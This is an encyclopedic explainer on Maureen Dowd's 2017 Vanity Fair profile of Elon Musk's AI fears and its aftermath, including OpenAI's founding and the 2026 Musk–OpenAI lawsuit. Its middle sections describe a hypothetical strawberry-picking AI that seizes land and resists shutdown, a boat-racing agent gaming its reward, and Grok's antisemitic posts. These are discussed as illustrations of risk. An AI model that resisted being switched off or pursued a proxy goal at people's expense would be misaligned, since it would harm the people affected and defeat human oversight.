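# Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair article on Elon Musk and the dangers of AI

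## What was the article, and what lay behind it?

"Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse" is a magazine feature by the American journalist Maureen Dowd about the entrepreneur Elon Musk and his fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Vanity Fair put it online in late March 2017 and ran it in the April issue. The printed version had another title, "Elon Musk's Future Shock", and started on page 116, according to Vanity Fair's *Contributors* page for that issue. On 27 March Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, was already recommending it to readers of Fortune's technology newsletter. (The date in the Center for Genetics and Society's *AI OK?*, the March issue, is a slip.)

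The article profiles Musk and describes people who agreed or disagreed with him. *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017), a blog post that excerpted the article the day it appeared, includes the standfirst, in which the editors promised an inside look at Musk's efforts "to save humanity from machine-learning overlords".

Musk was then chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. The article contrasted him with three men who took a calmer view of AI. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that he had co-founded and that Google bought in 2014, so he worked indirectly for Page. Mark Zuckerberg was chief executive of Facebook. Musk knew them all. Page was a friend, and Musk had invested in DeepMind to keep a "wary eye" on it, according to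 Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017). In 2015 Musk had helped found OpenAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory.

Dowd came to the subject as a political columnist. She had worked at the New York Times since 1983, written a column there since 1995, and won a Pulitzer Prize in 1999 for her columns on Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky. She writes about powerful people through their personalities, in a caustic style full of nicknames and film references, and some early critics complained that she focused on personality at the expense of policy. "In Washington, we worry merely about the existential threat known as President Trump," she told Vanity Fair, adding that people in Silicon Valley also worried about "our A.I. progeny".

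### The 2014 column

Dowd had written about the dangers of AI before. In *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, Dowd (2014) used the trailer for a television film about a storm of sharks as an excuse to "worry about rampaging robots", and she discussed many of the people who would appear in the 2017 article. The first was Musk, who had told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them rather than to profit, in case of "scary outcomes" like the killer machines of the *Terminator* films.

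She also described the hopes of people at Google alongside him. Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering there, was trying to get AI to match human intelligence by 2029, and he expected what he calls the singularity, when computers overtake human brains, by 2045. Brin thought that machines would someday reason and do things better than people, and Page spoke of a coming "time of abundance". She gave Hassabis one sentence, describing him as a game designer, neuroscientist and former child chess prodigy whose company Google had bought that January.

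The doubts in the column came from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and author, who told Dowd that nobody had yet figured out how to make a robot that can think for itself. He said that what the industry called a brain was "a giant mash-up of real brains". Translation software, for instance, reuses phrases written by human translators, whom the companies behind it do not pay. On this view, companies were putting people out of work by using other people's unpaid labour and calling it intelligence, and machines were not about to replace anyone by thinking for themselves.

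Dowd's column therefore already covered Musk's alarm, Google's optimism and Lanier's scepticism by the summer of 2014. It did not include Zuckerberg, and OpenAI did not exist yet. The column's sourcing was also thinner. Of these people, only Lanier seems to have spoken to Dowd for it. She took Musk's views from television, Kurzweil's at least partly from the London *Observer*, and Page's and Brin's from their joint interview with the investor Vinod Khosla.

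Dowd (2023) wrote in *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse* that she had interviewed Musk and three of his co-founders, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, at OpenAI's makeshift San Francisco headquarters in 2016. In another column, which the blogger Tony (2025) reprinted in full in *Maureen Dowd*, she remembered driving around Silicon Valley "in 2017", talking to "tech gods for a magazine piece". She named Vanity Fair in neither column, but the people and dates fit the article. Since it came out in March 2017, she must have done much of the reporting in 2016.

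Part of the story was already in print by then. Over dinner, Musk had told his biographer Ashlee Vance that he was "really worried" that Page might be building a fleet of AI-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind. Vance included the conversation in his 2015 book, and reports such as BetaNews' *Elon Musk is afraid Larry Page might end up destroying the world* (2015) repeated it.

### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

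Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hetzner (2024), in *Hollywood tycoon Ari Emanuel blasts OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, describes it as "a machine powerful enough to think and reason like a human". Superintelligence is a more advanced AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, such as a large enough asteroid. Musk claimed in a 2014 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI is the "biggest existential threat".

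The three ideas are connected by an argument that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. NowComment's *Why Elon Musk Fears Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of a 2018 article, gives a short version. If engineers built an AI that was as good as a human at inventing new methods of machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, that AI could take over the work of improving AI, including itself. This self-improving AI might quickly become much better at the work than any human. If the resulting superintelligence had aims that conflicted with human ones, its makers could not simply switch it off and try again, because, in Bostrom's words, "it would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences". They would get only one attempt, like engineers who cannot repair a rocket after lift-off.

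A sceptic in 2017 could reject this argument at several points. AGI might be centuries away, each improvement might be harder than the last until progress stopped, or engineers might learn how to give machines safe aims long before it mattered. Most of the people in Dowd's article who disagreed with Musk doubted one of the argument's premises or thought AGI was too distant to plan for, without denying that the argument was coherent.

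### What AI could do in early 2017

In the opening of the article, which Bill Taylor reprinted for readers of Financial Advisor magazine, Dowd wrote that the field was "still far from the powerful, self-evolving software that haunts Musk". She listed the AI that ordinary people were using. Facebook's software targeted advertisements, tagged photographs and chose what went into the news feed. Apple and Microsoft had their voice assistants, Siri and Cortana, and Google had its search engine.

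The main exception was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. According to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), DeepMind unveiled the program on 27 January 2016, after it had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. A few months later it beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade, with moves that baffled human experts. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, so a program cannot win by calculation alone, and top researchers had assumed that a machine would need another ten years. Two weeks before the unveiling, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist.

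AlphaGo could only play Go. Outside board games, AI was still clumsy. Even in 2018, self-driving cars had trouble anticipating a cyclist's movements or recognising a plastic bag flapping in the road, as the article on NowComment points out. Metz also describes a system that OpenAI trained to win as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game. It won points by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. The example is trivial, but it illustrates the worry about superintelligence, because the system earned the reward its makers had set by behaving nothing like they had wanted.

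Informed people drew opposite conclusions from AI's record. The leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI believed that the self-learning methods behind AlphaGo could lead to superintelligence, and that progress would speed up. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, thought existing systems were too limited for worrying about superintelligence to make sense. He said in 2018 that the idea that one should start worrying was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

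### The public debate before the article

Bostrom's book had made that fringe argument famous, and perhaps respectable, and Musk was one of the book's best promoters. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote on Twitter in August 2014, recommending the book and calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates voiced similar concerns.

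In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on existential risks and had Musk and Hawking among its scientific advisers, published an open letter on AI. It had passed the text round its first conference, in Puerto Rico, a week or so earlier. The letter itself was mild. Its signatories wrote that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and they asked for research on how to get such benefits while avoiding the "pitfalls". An accompanying document of twelve pages went into detail and divided the problem of safe AI into four:

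- verification, or whether the engineers have built the system correctly
- validity, or whether it was the right thing to build in the first place
- security
- control, or whether people can still repair a system that turns out to be faulty

More than 150 people initially signed the letter, including Musk, Hawking, academic AI researchers and the entrepreneurs behind DeepMind. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who felt that one-sided coverage was giving their field a bad name. He found that common ground by calling for research without taking a position on how likely disaster was. The signatures of Musk and DeepMind's founders therefore show little more than that they all thought safety was worth studying.

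Two years later, in January 2017, the institute held a private meeting at the Asilomar Hotel in Pacific Grove, California. It chose the site to recall a 1975 meeting in the same town, where geneticists had discussed whether their work would end up harming the world. Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom, LeCun and Etzioni attended. Metz describes a nine-person panel on the second day at which each speaker had to answer whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no. The room laughed because everybody knew he believed it was possible. He later added, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." Asked how people could best live alongside superintelligence, he replied that they would need a direct connection between brain and machine.

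Dowd's article came out about two months after the Asilomar meeting. It reached a larger and quite different audience, and most of its readers were probably seeing these arguments for the first time.

### Whom Dowd interviewed, and whom she quoted

getAbstract's *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* describes the piece as a "survey of some of the leading voices", and there is evidence that many of them talked to Dowd herself. Vanity Fair says that she spoke to Musk and to "other Silicon Valley leaders", whom it does not name. Altman, who also ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, spoke with Dowd and Musk together. He told them that the next few decades would lead either to "self-destruction" or to human descendants who colonise the universe, and Musk agreed. Tegmark, who was on the worried side, told Dowd that people invented the fire extinguisher after they had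 messed up with fire, and the seat belt after they had messed up with cars, but that with nuclear weapons and AI, "we don't want to learn from our mistakes."

Vance, the biographer, assured Dowd that Musk's fear was sincere, saying "Elon is brutally logical." Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher who had just left the Chinese search company Baidu, was cooler. He found it "fascinating" how quickly Musk had "inserted himself into the conversation on A.I.", and thought Musk saw accurately how much value the technology would create. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal with Musk and was advising Donald Trump, told her about an investor in DeepMind who joked as he left a meeting that he should shoot Hassabis, since humanity would not get another chance to save itself. Thiel had invested in both SpaceX and DeepMind, and Musk and Hassabis met at one of his conferences in 2012,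 according to The News International's *Elon Musk*.

It is harder to tell whether some of the others spoke to Dowd. She quotes Kurzweil's view that "both the promise and peril are deeply intertwined", which he may have given to her or elsewhere. Lanier, by then at Microsoft, is again the sceptic. Dowd also includes Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who had once feared that computers would replace people. Fortune (2015) reported that he no longer did, because he thought machines would not be able to for hundreds of years and would by then be clever enough to know that they must preserve nature, including humans. Shane Legg, Hassabis's partner at DeepMind, has the bleakest view, that human extinction "will probably occur" and that technology will likely play a part. Dowd wrote that Thiel "told me" his story but that Legg "stated flatly" his opinion, so she probably took the Legg quotation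 from another source.

The remaining three men were on the other side of the argument from Musk. Dowd opened with a conversation between Hassabis and Musk in the SpaceX canteen, and gave no source for it in the passage that Taylor reprinted. Her aside about what Musk "says", in the present tense, suggests that she had discussed the scene with Musk, at least. It is uncertain whether Hassabis gave her his own version.

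The more serious gap is Page's side of the story. The Center for Genetics and Society counts him among the people in the article, as "an optimist", but none of the press reports mentions him speaking to Dowd. Musk describes his "many conversations with Larry" in the excerpt that the blogger copied, and the opinion in Newser that Page might produce "something evil by accident" is also Musk's. Dowd may have asked Page for an interview without success. Readers still learned what Page believed mainly from Musk, who was a poor source for Page's views because he was trying to stop him.

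Zuckerberg also seems not to have been interviewed. Newser describes him as "throwing shade" at Musk, a phrase that suits public remarks better than an interview. The two men did not quarrel openly until July 2017, four months after the article, when Zuckerberg criticised Musk's views during a live broadcast from his backyard, as Lui (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*.

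## What did Musk fear, and why did he help to found OpenAI?

Musk believed that AI would overtake human intelligence, and he feared that a machine much more capable than people could destroy them while carrying out an ordinary task, even if nobody had built it as a weapon and it did not hate them. He also believed that well-meaning engineers might build such a machine by accident, which is why he could worry about Page, a friend, without suspecting him of bad intentions.

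Musk defended his claim that machines will overtake people mostly by explaining why others doubted it. In a 2020 telephone interview with Dowd, which the Irish Times published, he said that very clever people cannot imagine a computer matching their own intelligence, and he called this hubris. That may explain why some people resist the idea, but it is not evidence that the idea is true. He also cited his experience of working with AI at Tesla. This part of his case was less disputed than he made it sound, since the other speakers on the panel at Asilomar had all agreed that superintelligence was possible. They disagreed much more about when it would come and whether it would be dangerous.

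### The strawberry picker

To explain how a harmless task could end in disaster, Musk imagined an AI that picks strawberries. A post on the website of the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes the example as the financial columnist Matt Levine retold it, and treats it as Musk's version of Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Levine gives little more than the beginning and the end. With the middle filled in, it goes like this:

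1. Engineers build an AI to pick strawberries, and score it by how many it picks.
2. The AI can redesign itself, and it keeps every change that raises the score. It gets faster and misses less fruit.
3. Eventually it picks every ripe strawberry in the field. Better picking cannot raise the score any more, but extra strawberries can, so it starts planting.
4. Houses, roads and other crops take up most of the remaining land. They add nothing to the score, so it clears them.
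5. People try to stop it. A machine that is off picks no strawberries, so it resists, and if it is capable enough it wins. It can then "convert the entire surface of the Earth into strawberry fields".

The machine never becomes angry or evil. But the story works only if the machine's goal has no limit, it has the power to act on that goal, and nobody can switch it off.

An AI ordered to fill forty crates and stop might still use up endless resources on checking its count, because it could never be completely certain that the count was correct. For this reason, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that such a limit protects people less than one might think. Sensible engineers would also try to give the machine a goal that included not flattening houses, but they might fail. OpenAI failed to set the right goal even for a system that played a boat-racing video game.

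The example cheats a little over power. A strawberry picker that improves at picking gets a better eye for ripe fruit and a gentler grip, neither of which would help it to defeat an army, just as AlphaGo's skill was of no use outside Go. Musk's machine therefore has to be an AGI, as good at strategy and persuasion as it is at fruit, and the reader has to accept that somebody would put an AGI to work on a farm. (This is less odd than it sounds, if general systems become cheap.)

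People can turn off any machine that exists today, at least in principle. The worry is that a future machine could foresee the attempt and resist it. Almost any goal would give it a reason to stay on, even without an instinct for survival. Dowd later described OpenAI's purpose as making sure that AI had "guardrails and kill switches", so its founders hoped to ensure that people could still turn such a machine off.

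The O'Reilly post objects instead that people are already covering the world in car parks without any help from AI, and that "our fears of AI are really fears of ourselves". Its example is a farm in Silicon Valley where the father of the author's friend grew strawberries. He lost the farm when the United States interned him with other Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and it became a car park. This is a fair point about priorities, but it does not refute Musk, because his argument is about a machine that people could not stop, whereas they can sue, outvote or persuade a property developer.

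### Watching, warning and building

Musk first tried to address the danger by investing in DeepMind, which let him see the company's work but not control it. That arrangement ended when Google bought the company. He also tried warning people. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he told a court in 2026 that he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", until his brother called it "a buzzkill", and that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety, so its purpose is best treated as Musk's own claim.

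Helping to found OpenAI was a much bigger step. Musk testified that it would not exist if Page had not called him a "speciesist", someone who favours their own species. Newser's description of the laboratory as a nonprofit meant to provide "oversight" of AI is misleading, because OpenAI had no authority over Google or anyone else and could only compete with them. The founders planned to build powerful AI themselves, without shareholders who expected a return, and to share the benefits widely. Altman gave a similar reason at the trial, saying the founders did not believe that AGI should be "under the control of any one person", however well-meaning, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

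The obvious objection to this plan is that if AI might destroy humanity, another laboratory adds to the danger, because competition pushes everyone to hurry and leaves less time to work on safety. OpenAI even recruited Sutskever from Google, which infuriated Page. Sharing the technology may stop one company or tyrant from controlling everyone else, but it does nothing to prevent an accident like the one in the strawberry problem, and it increases the number of people who could cause one.

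Musk's side could reply that Google was going to build AGI anyway. It already owned DeepMind, and without a serious rival it might have ended up with all the power that AGI brings, under a co-founder who, by Musk's account, did not much care whether humans or machines prevailed. Adding a careful rival might then be worthwhile even if it sped up development. That depends on the rival staying careful under competition, and the evidence on that is not encouraging. When OpenAI later defended its change into a commercial company, its lawyers argued that it had needed the money for an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Nobody knows whether Google would have behaved better or worse without OpenAI.

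### Brain links and Mars

Musk had two more remedies in case the others failed. One was Neuralink, his project to connect brains to computers. In April 2017, a few weeks after Dowd's article, he wrote on Twitter that Neuralink's aim was "to avoid AI becoming other", as Fortune reported. He seems to have thought that if people merged with AI, there would be no separate machine for them to lose to. According to Newser's account of the article, Musk thought people were only a handful of years from communicating with their computers and phones through a "neural lace", a mesh implanted in the brain.

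A faster connection would not necessarily make the brain faster, however. A self-improving AI could keep redesigning itself while its human partner's neurons stayed the same, and the human might eventually contribute very little. The implants would also have to be safe, cheap and common before superintelligence arrived.

The other remedy was to settle Mars, which would serve as a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on humanity. A self-sustaining colony would be good protection against an asteroid or an engineered virus, which Dowd also mentioned in her 2020 interview. It would offer little protection against superintelligence, because a machine that could defeat everybody on Earth could presumably also build a rocket, and the strawberry picker would have a reason to build one once it ran out of land.

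Musk could consistently pursue several defences at once, but OpenAI could undermine the others. Neuralink and the Mars colony both needed time, probably decades, and a successful OpenAI would bring AGI sooner.

### The billion dollars

The "billion-dollar" in Dowd's title matches the sum that OpenAI's backers together pledged when they announced the laboratory in December 2015. Musk was one of several backers, and he gave $38 million over several years, according to Michigan Public (2026), which is less than 4 per cent of the pledge. In one court filing, Musk put his contributions at about $44 million, and in 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated $100 million, which would be a tenth of the pledge.

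The founders stressed that they were not interested in money. "We are explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves," Sutskever told Dowd when she visited in 2016. Brockman told her that it was not enough to produce the technology, "toss it over the fence" and leave the world to work out what to do with it. When Dowd returned to these remarks in 2023, she thought OpenAI was now tossing "a lot of alarming stuff over the fence" and that Altman was less interested in the danger than in investors.

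Brockman revealed at the 2026 trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. He and Sutskever may still have meant what they said in 2016 and changed their minds later. Evidence from the following year raises more doubt about Brockman's sincerity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* describes a September 2017 email in which Shivon Zilis, a fellow board member, told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". The judge compared this with a private note that Brockman wrote two months later, and she refused to throw out Musk's fraud allegation before the trial.

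### Musk leaves, and OpenAI changes form

By then the founders were arguing about money and control. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive. In early 2018 Musk proposed to take charge, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by folding OpenAI into Tesla, but the other founders refused. He left the board that February, citing a conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI, and later stopped giving money. Altman testified that he felt Musk "had abandoned us".

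OpenAI then set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft began investing in 2019. In 2025, after months of negotiation with California's attorney general, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site. By May 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion. OpenAI is no longer the laboratory without investors that its founders described to Dowd.

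In 2023 Musk founded a competitor, xAI, which was a for-profit company from early on and now belongs to SpaceX. At the trial, he testified that nobody who wanted to make money from AI should control it, because otherwise it might end up "killing us all", but he later had to acknowledge that xAI was for-profit too. Savitt suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Musk's 2018 proposal supports this, because it shows that he could accept a for-profit OpenAI if he ran it. A person who sincerely feared AI might still want to run the leading laboratory himself, but that is very close to the concentration of power that OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent.

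The conduct of xAI has not helped Musk's case either. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company had to delete most of the worst posts. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, wrote that Musk had put speed before safety to overtake Altman. That autumn Dowd (2025), in *If you’re not worried about AI, time to take another look*, was startled by Grok's "companions", one of which was a blonde anime character in a corset. Musk also planned to put Grok into Tesla's Optimus robots and to build them by the "legion", meaning 5,000 at a time, though ten years earlier he had worried that Page might be building a fleet of intelligent robots.

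### The lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in early 2024. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity he had funded into a business, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He sought the removal of Altman and Brockman, an end to the for-profit structure, and up to $150 billion, which he later asked the court to direct to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that his donations had no conditions attached, and that he was a jealous competitor.

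On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, along with one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach the trust. Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits. They did not decide whether the founders had made Musk a binding promise, or whether anyone had broken it. They also did not consider whether he was right about AI, because the judge had ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

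Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as warning of "a precedent to loot charities". Gonzalez Rogers thought an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

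Other litigation between Musk and OpenAI continues. The trial did not cover Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law, but in July he won an order that could lead the court to consider it. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, were unsure that the claim would get far, given the judge's scepticism. His AI company also has an antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, over Apple's use of ChatGPT in its devices. The company has already settled with Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A third case ended in June 2026, when a San Francisco judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

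### The 2020 forecast

In the summer of 2020, Musk told Dowd that "we're headed toward a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans", and that he expected it in less than five years. He added that this did not mean "everything goes to hell in five years", only that things would get "unstable or weird". At the time, people in Silicon Valley were excited about GPT-3, a new language model from OpenAI, the laboratory Musk had left.

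The five years ran out in the summer of 2025. That July Musk presented Grok 4 and called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". Even if this was true, a machine that beats most graduate students is not vastly smarter than humans, so the forecast failed by Musk's own description of Grok. The forecast looks better as of December 2026. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but it still does worse than a competent professional on many ordinary freelance jobs. Musk's date was too early, but he was much less wrong than anyone who had expected to wait for centuries.

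By the time of the Grok 4 presentation, Musk's mood had changed more than his forecast. He said there that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. He still found the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

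## How did Page, Hassabis and Zuckerberg see the danger?

All three were less worried than Musk, but for different reasons. Page apparently doubted that it would be a tragedy if machines took over from people. Hassabis agreed that superintelligence could be dangerous but thought there was time to prepare. Zuckerberg thought the danger was too remote to justify delaying useful work.

### Page's time of abundance

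Page's own public comments about AI were mostly about jobs. In the 2014 interview that Dowd quoted in her column, he predicted a "time of abundance" in which people could meet their needs more easily and have more time for their families and interests. He accepted that machines would put people out of work, but said this would be nothing new because "90 percent of people used to be farmers".

One weakness of the comparison is that farm labourers could find other work because a tractor cannot teach a class or keep accounts. An AGI could do those jobs too, so displaced workers might have nowhere to go. Lanier joked to Dowd that "the only person with a secure job will be Larry Page". There might still be abundance, but most people would depend on what the machines' owners agreed to share, or what governments made them share.

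Page said nothing there about extinction, and most of what is known about his views on it comes from Musk. In *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, an excerpt from his 2015 biography, Vance writes that Musk expected Page might produce "something evil by accident" because Musk thought Page's good nature led him to assume machines would always do as people told them.

### The "speciesist" quarrel

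Musk later made a more serious charge, that Page would not have minded if the machines stopped obeying. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, says they argued about this at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, California. Musk said that without safeguards AI might make humans irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental nonsense and accused him of being a "specist", to which Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

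*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dates the quarrel two years later, to July 2015, on the first night of a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday. Musk and Page sat down by a fire pit after dinner, and some of the thirty or so guests came closer to listen. Page, who has a vocal cord disorder, spoke in a whisper. He said humans would eventually merge with machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. Page finally called him a "specieist", which Musk later described as "the last straw".

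Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species over digital life* (2023) points out that the dates given for the quarrel conflict. The date matters because it determines what the quarrel could have caused. If it happened in 2013, it could have turned Musk against Google's purchase of DeepMind, as Isaacson tells it. Musk tried to raise money to stop the sale, and at a party in Los Angeles he spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis, telling him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". If it happened in July 2015, Google had already owned DeepMind for well over a year, but the dinner with Altman that led to OpenAI was only a few weeks away.

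The later date is probably right. Metz and colleagues describe the occasion in more detail and interviewed two of the guests, and Musk testified in 2026 that the conversation took place in 2015. But Musk and Page had argued about AI on many late nights at Page's house, so Isaacson may have combined several arguments into one.

Musk gave the harshest account of Page's view at the trial in Oakland in April 2026. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* describes Musk as speaking in a monotone and becoming most animated when he got to Page. "I was like, 'This is nuts,'" he said. In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving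 robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Page also predicted a utopia in that conversation. That is hard to reconcile with calmly accepting extinction, unless he meant a utopia for machines.

Musk had been more careful three years earlier. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) quotes him telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that "at least my perception was" that Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. In court he presented this perception as something Page had said outright. He had a reason to put it starkly, because he wanted the jury to believe he had founded OpenAI as a charity to counter Google.

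Some of the story comes from the two party guests and Tegmark rather than from Musk. Tegmark recalled in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page had argued passionately that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* takes this from a Wall Street Journal essay, but dates the conversation to 2017 where the essay has 2015. Tegmark is not quite neutral, since Musk gave his institute $10 million in 2015, as Metz reported. Still, it is fairly safe to say that Page welcomed digital successors to humanity and called Musk a speciesist for objecting.

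It is much less certain that Page was content for those successors to kill everyone. At a TED conference in 2014, he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". This suggests that he cared whether humanity survived. Page does not seem to have answered Musk's account in public. He stopped running Alphabet in 2019 and has rarely given interviews since, so nobody outside his circle can be confident of what he thinks in 2026.

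### Would it matter if machines replaced people?

The word "speciesist" comes from arguments about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made the idea famous in the 1970s, criticising people who discount an animal's suffering just because the animal is not human. Page applied the idea to machines. According to Isaacson, he argued that if engineers could reproduce consciousness in a machine, it would be just as valuable as a person's. On that view, it would be prejudice to care whether humans or machines inherited the future.

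One can accept that a conscious machine would matter as much as a person and still reject the conclusion. A newborn's life is worth as much as her grandmother's, but nobody may kill the grandmother to make room for the child. Singer's principle would also protect people, because it requires everyone to give equal weight to equal interests, and a machine that swept humans aside would be ignoring theirs.

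Page's trust in competition is harder to defend. The intelligence that wins a contest for resources is the one best at getting resources, and it may have no other merit. The strawberry picker would do very well in such a contest, but it might have no experiences at all, and then nobody would be left to enjoy the strawberries. Musk's reply that he was "pro-human" stated his loyalty but didn't answer Page's argument. He could have granted that conscious machines would be valuable and asked how Page knew the winners would be conscious.

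Others in the industry hold views like Page's. The essay that Slashdot quotes calls them "Cheerful Apocalyptics", a small group with some influential members. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) discusses the quarrel alongside effective accelerationism. That movement regards technological progress as inevitable, and Business Insider accused it of not caring whether AI replaces humans.

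### The talk in the SpaceX canteen

Dowd's article opens with a scene in a canteen, where Musk offers Mars as a refuge from AI. Hassabis makes light of Musk's worry, replying with amusement that AI would simply follow people there.

Isaacson's account is nearly the reverse. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could become superintelligent and perhaps decide to get rid of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then decided Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind.

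Metz and colleagues give a third version, which combines elements of the other two. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless.

The joke about following people to Mars appears in two versions, so Hassabis probably made it. In both later versions, he is also the one who brings up AI. These versions are probably closer to the truth, partly because Musk had nothing to gain from a story in which someone else had to explain the danger to him. If they are right, Dowd's opening scene is misleading about Hassabis. He was less alarmed than Musk in 2017, but he had been thinking about the problem for longer and may have given Musk the idea.

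### Preparing in the quiet years

Hassabis had encountered the argument that AI could be dangerous before he founded DeepMind. He and his co-founders, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had connections to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. The founders believed that because they understood the risks, they were the right people to build AGI. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this. He said the benefits would be huge and the goal was to "mitigate the downsides" without pausing development.

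When Google and Facebook both tried to buy DeepMind, its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Google agreed and offered $650 million. Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google.

The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, with Musk, Page and Hassabis present. According to Isaacson, this was its only meeting, and Musk concluded that the board was worthless. Hassabis had told his staff for years that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought that was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He gave up on independence after larger companies began competing for researchers. In one auction, bids for Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor, and two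 of his graduate students reached $44 million.

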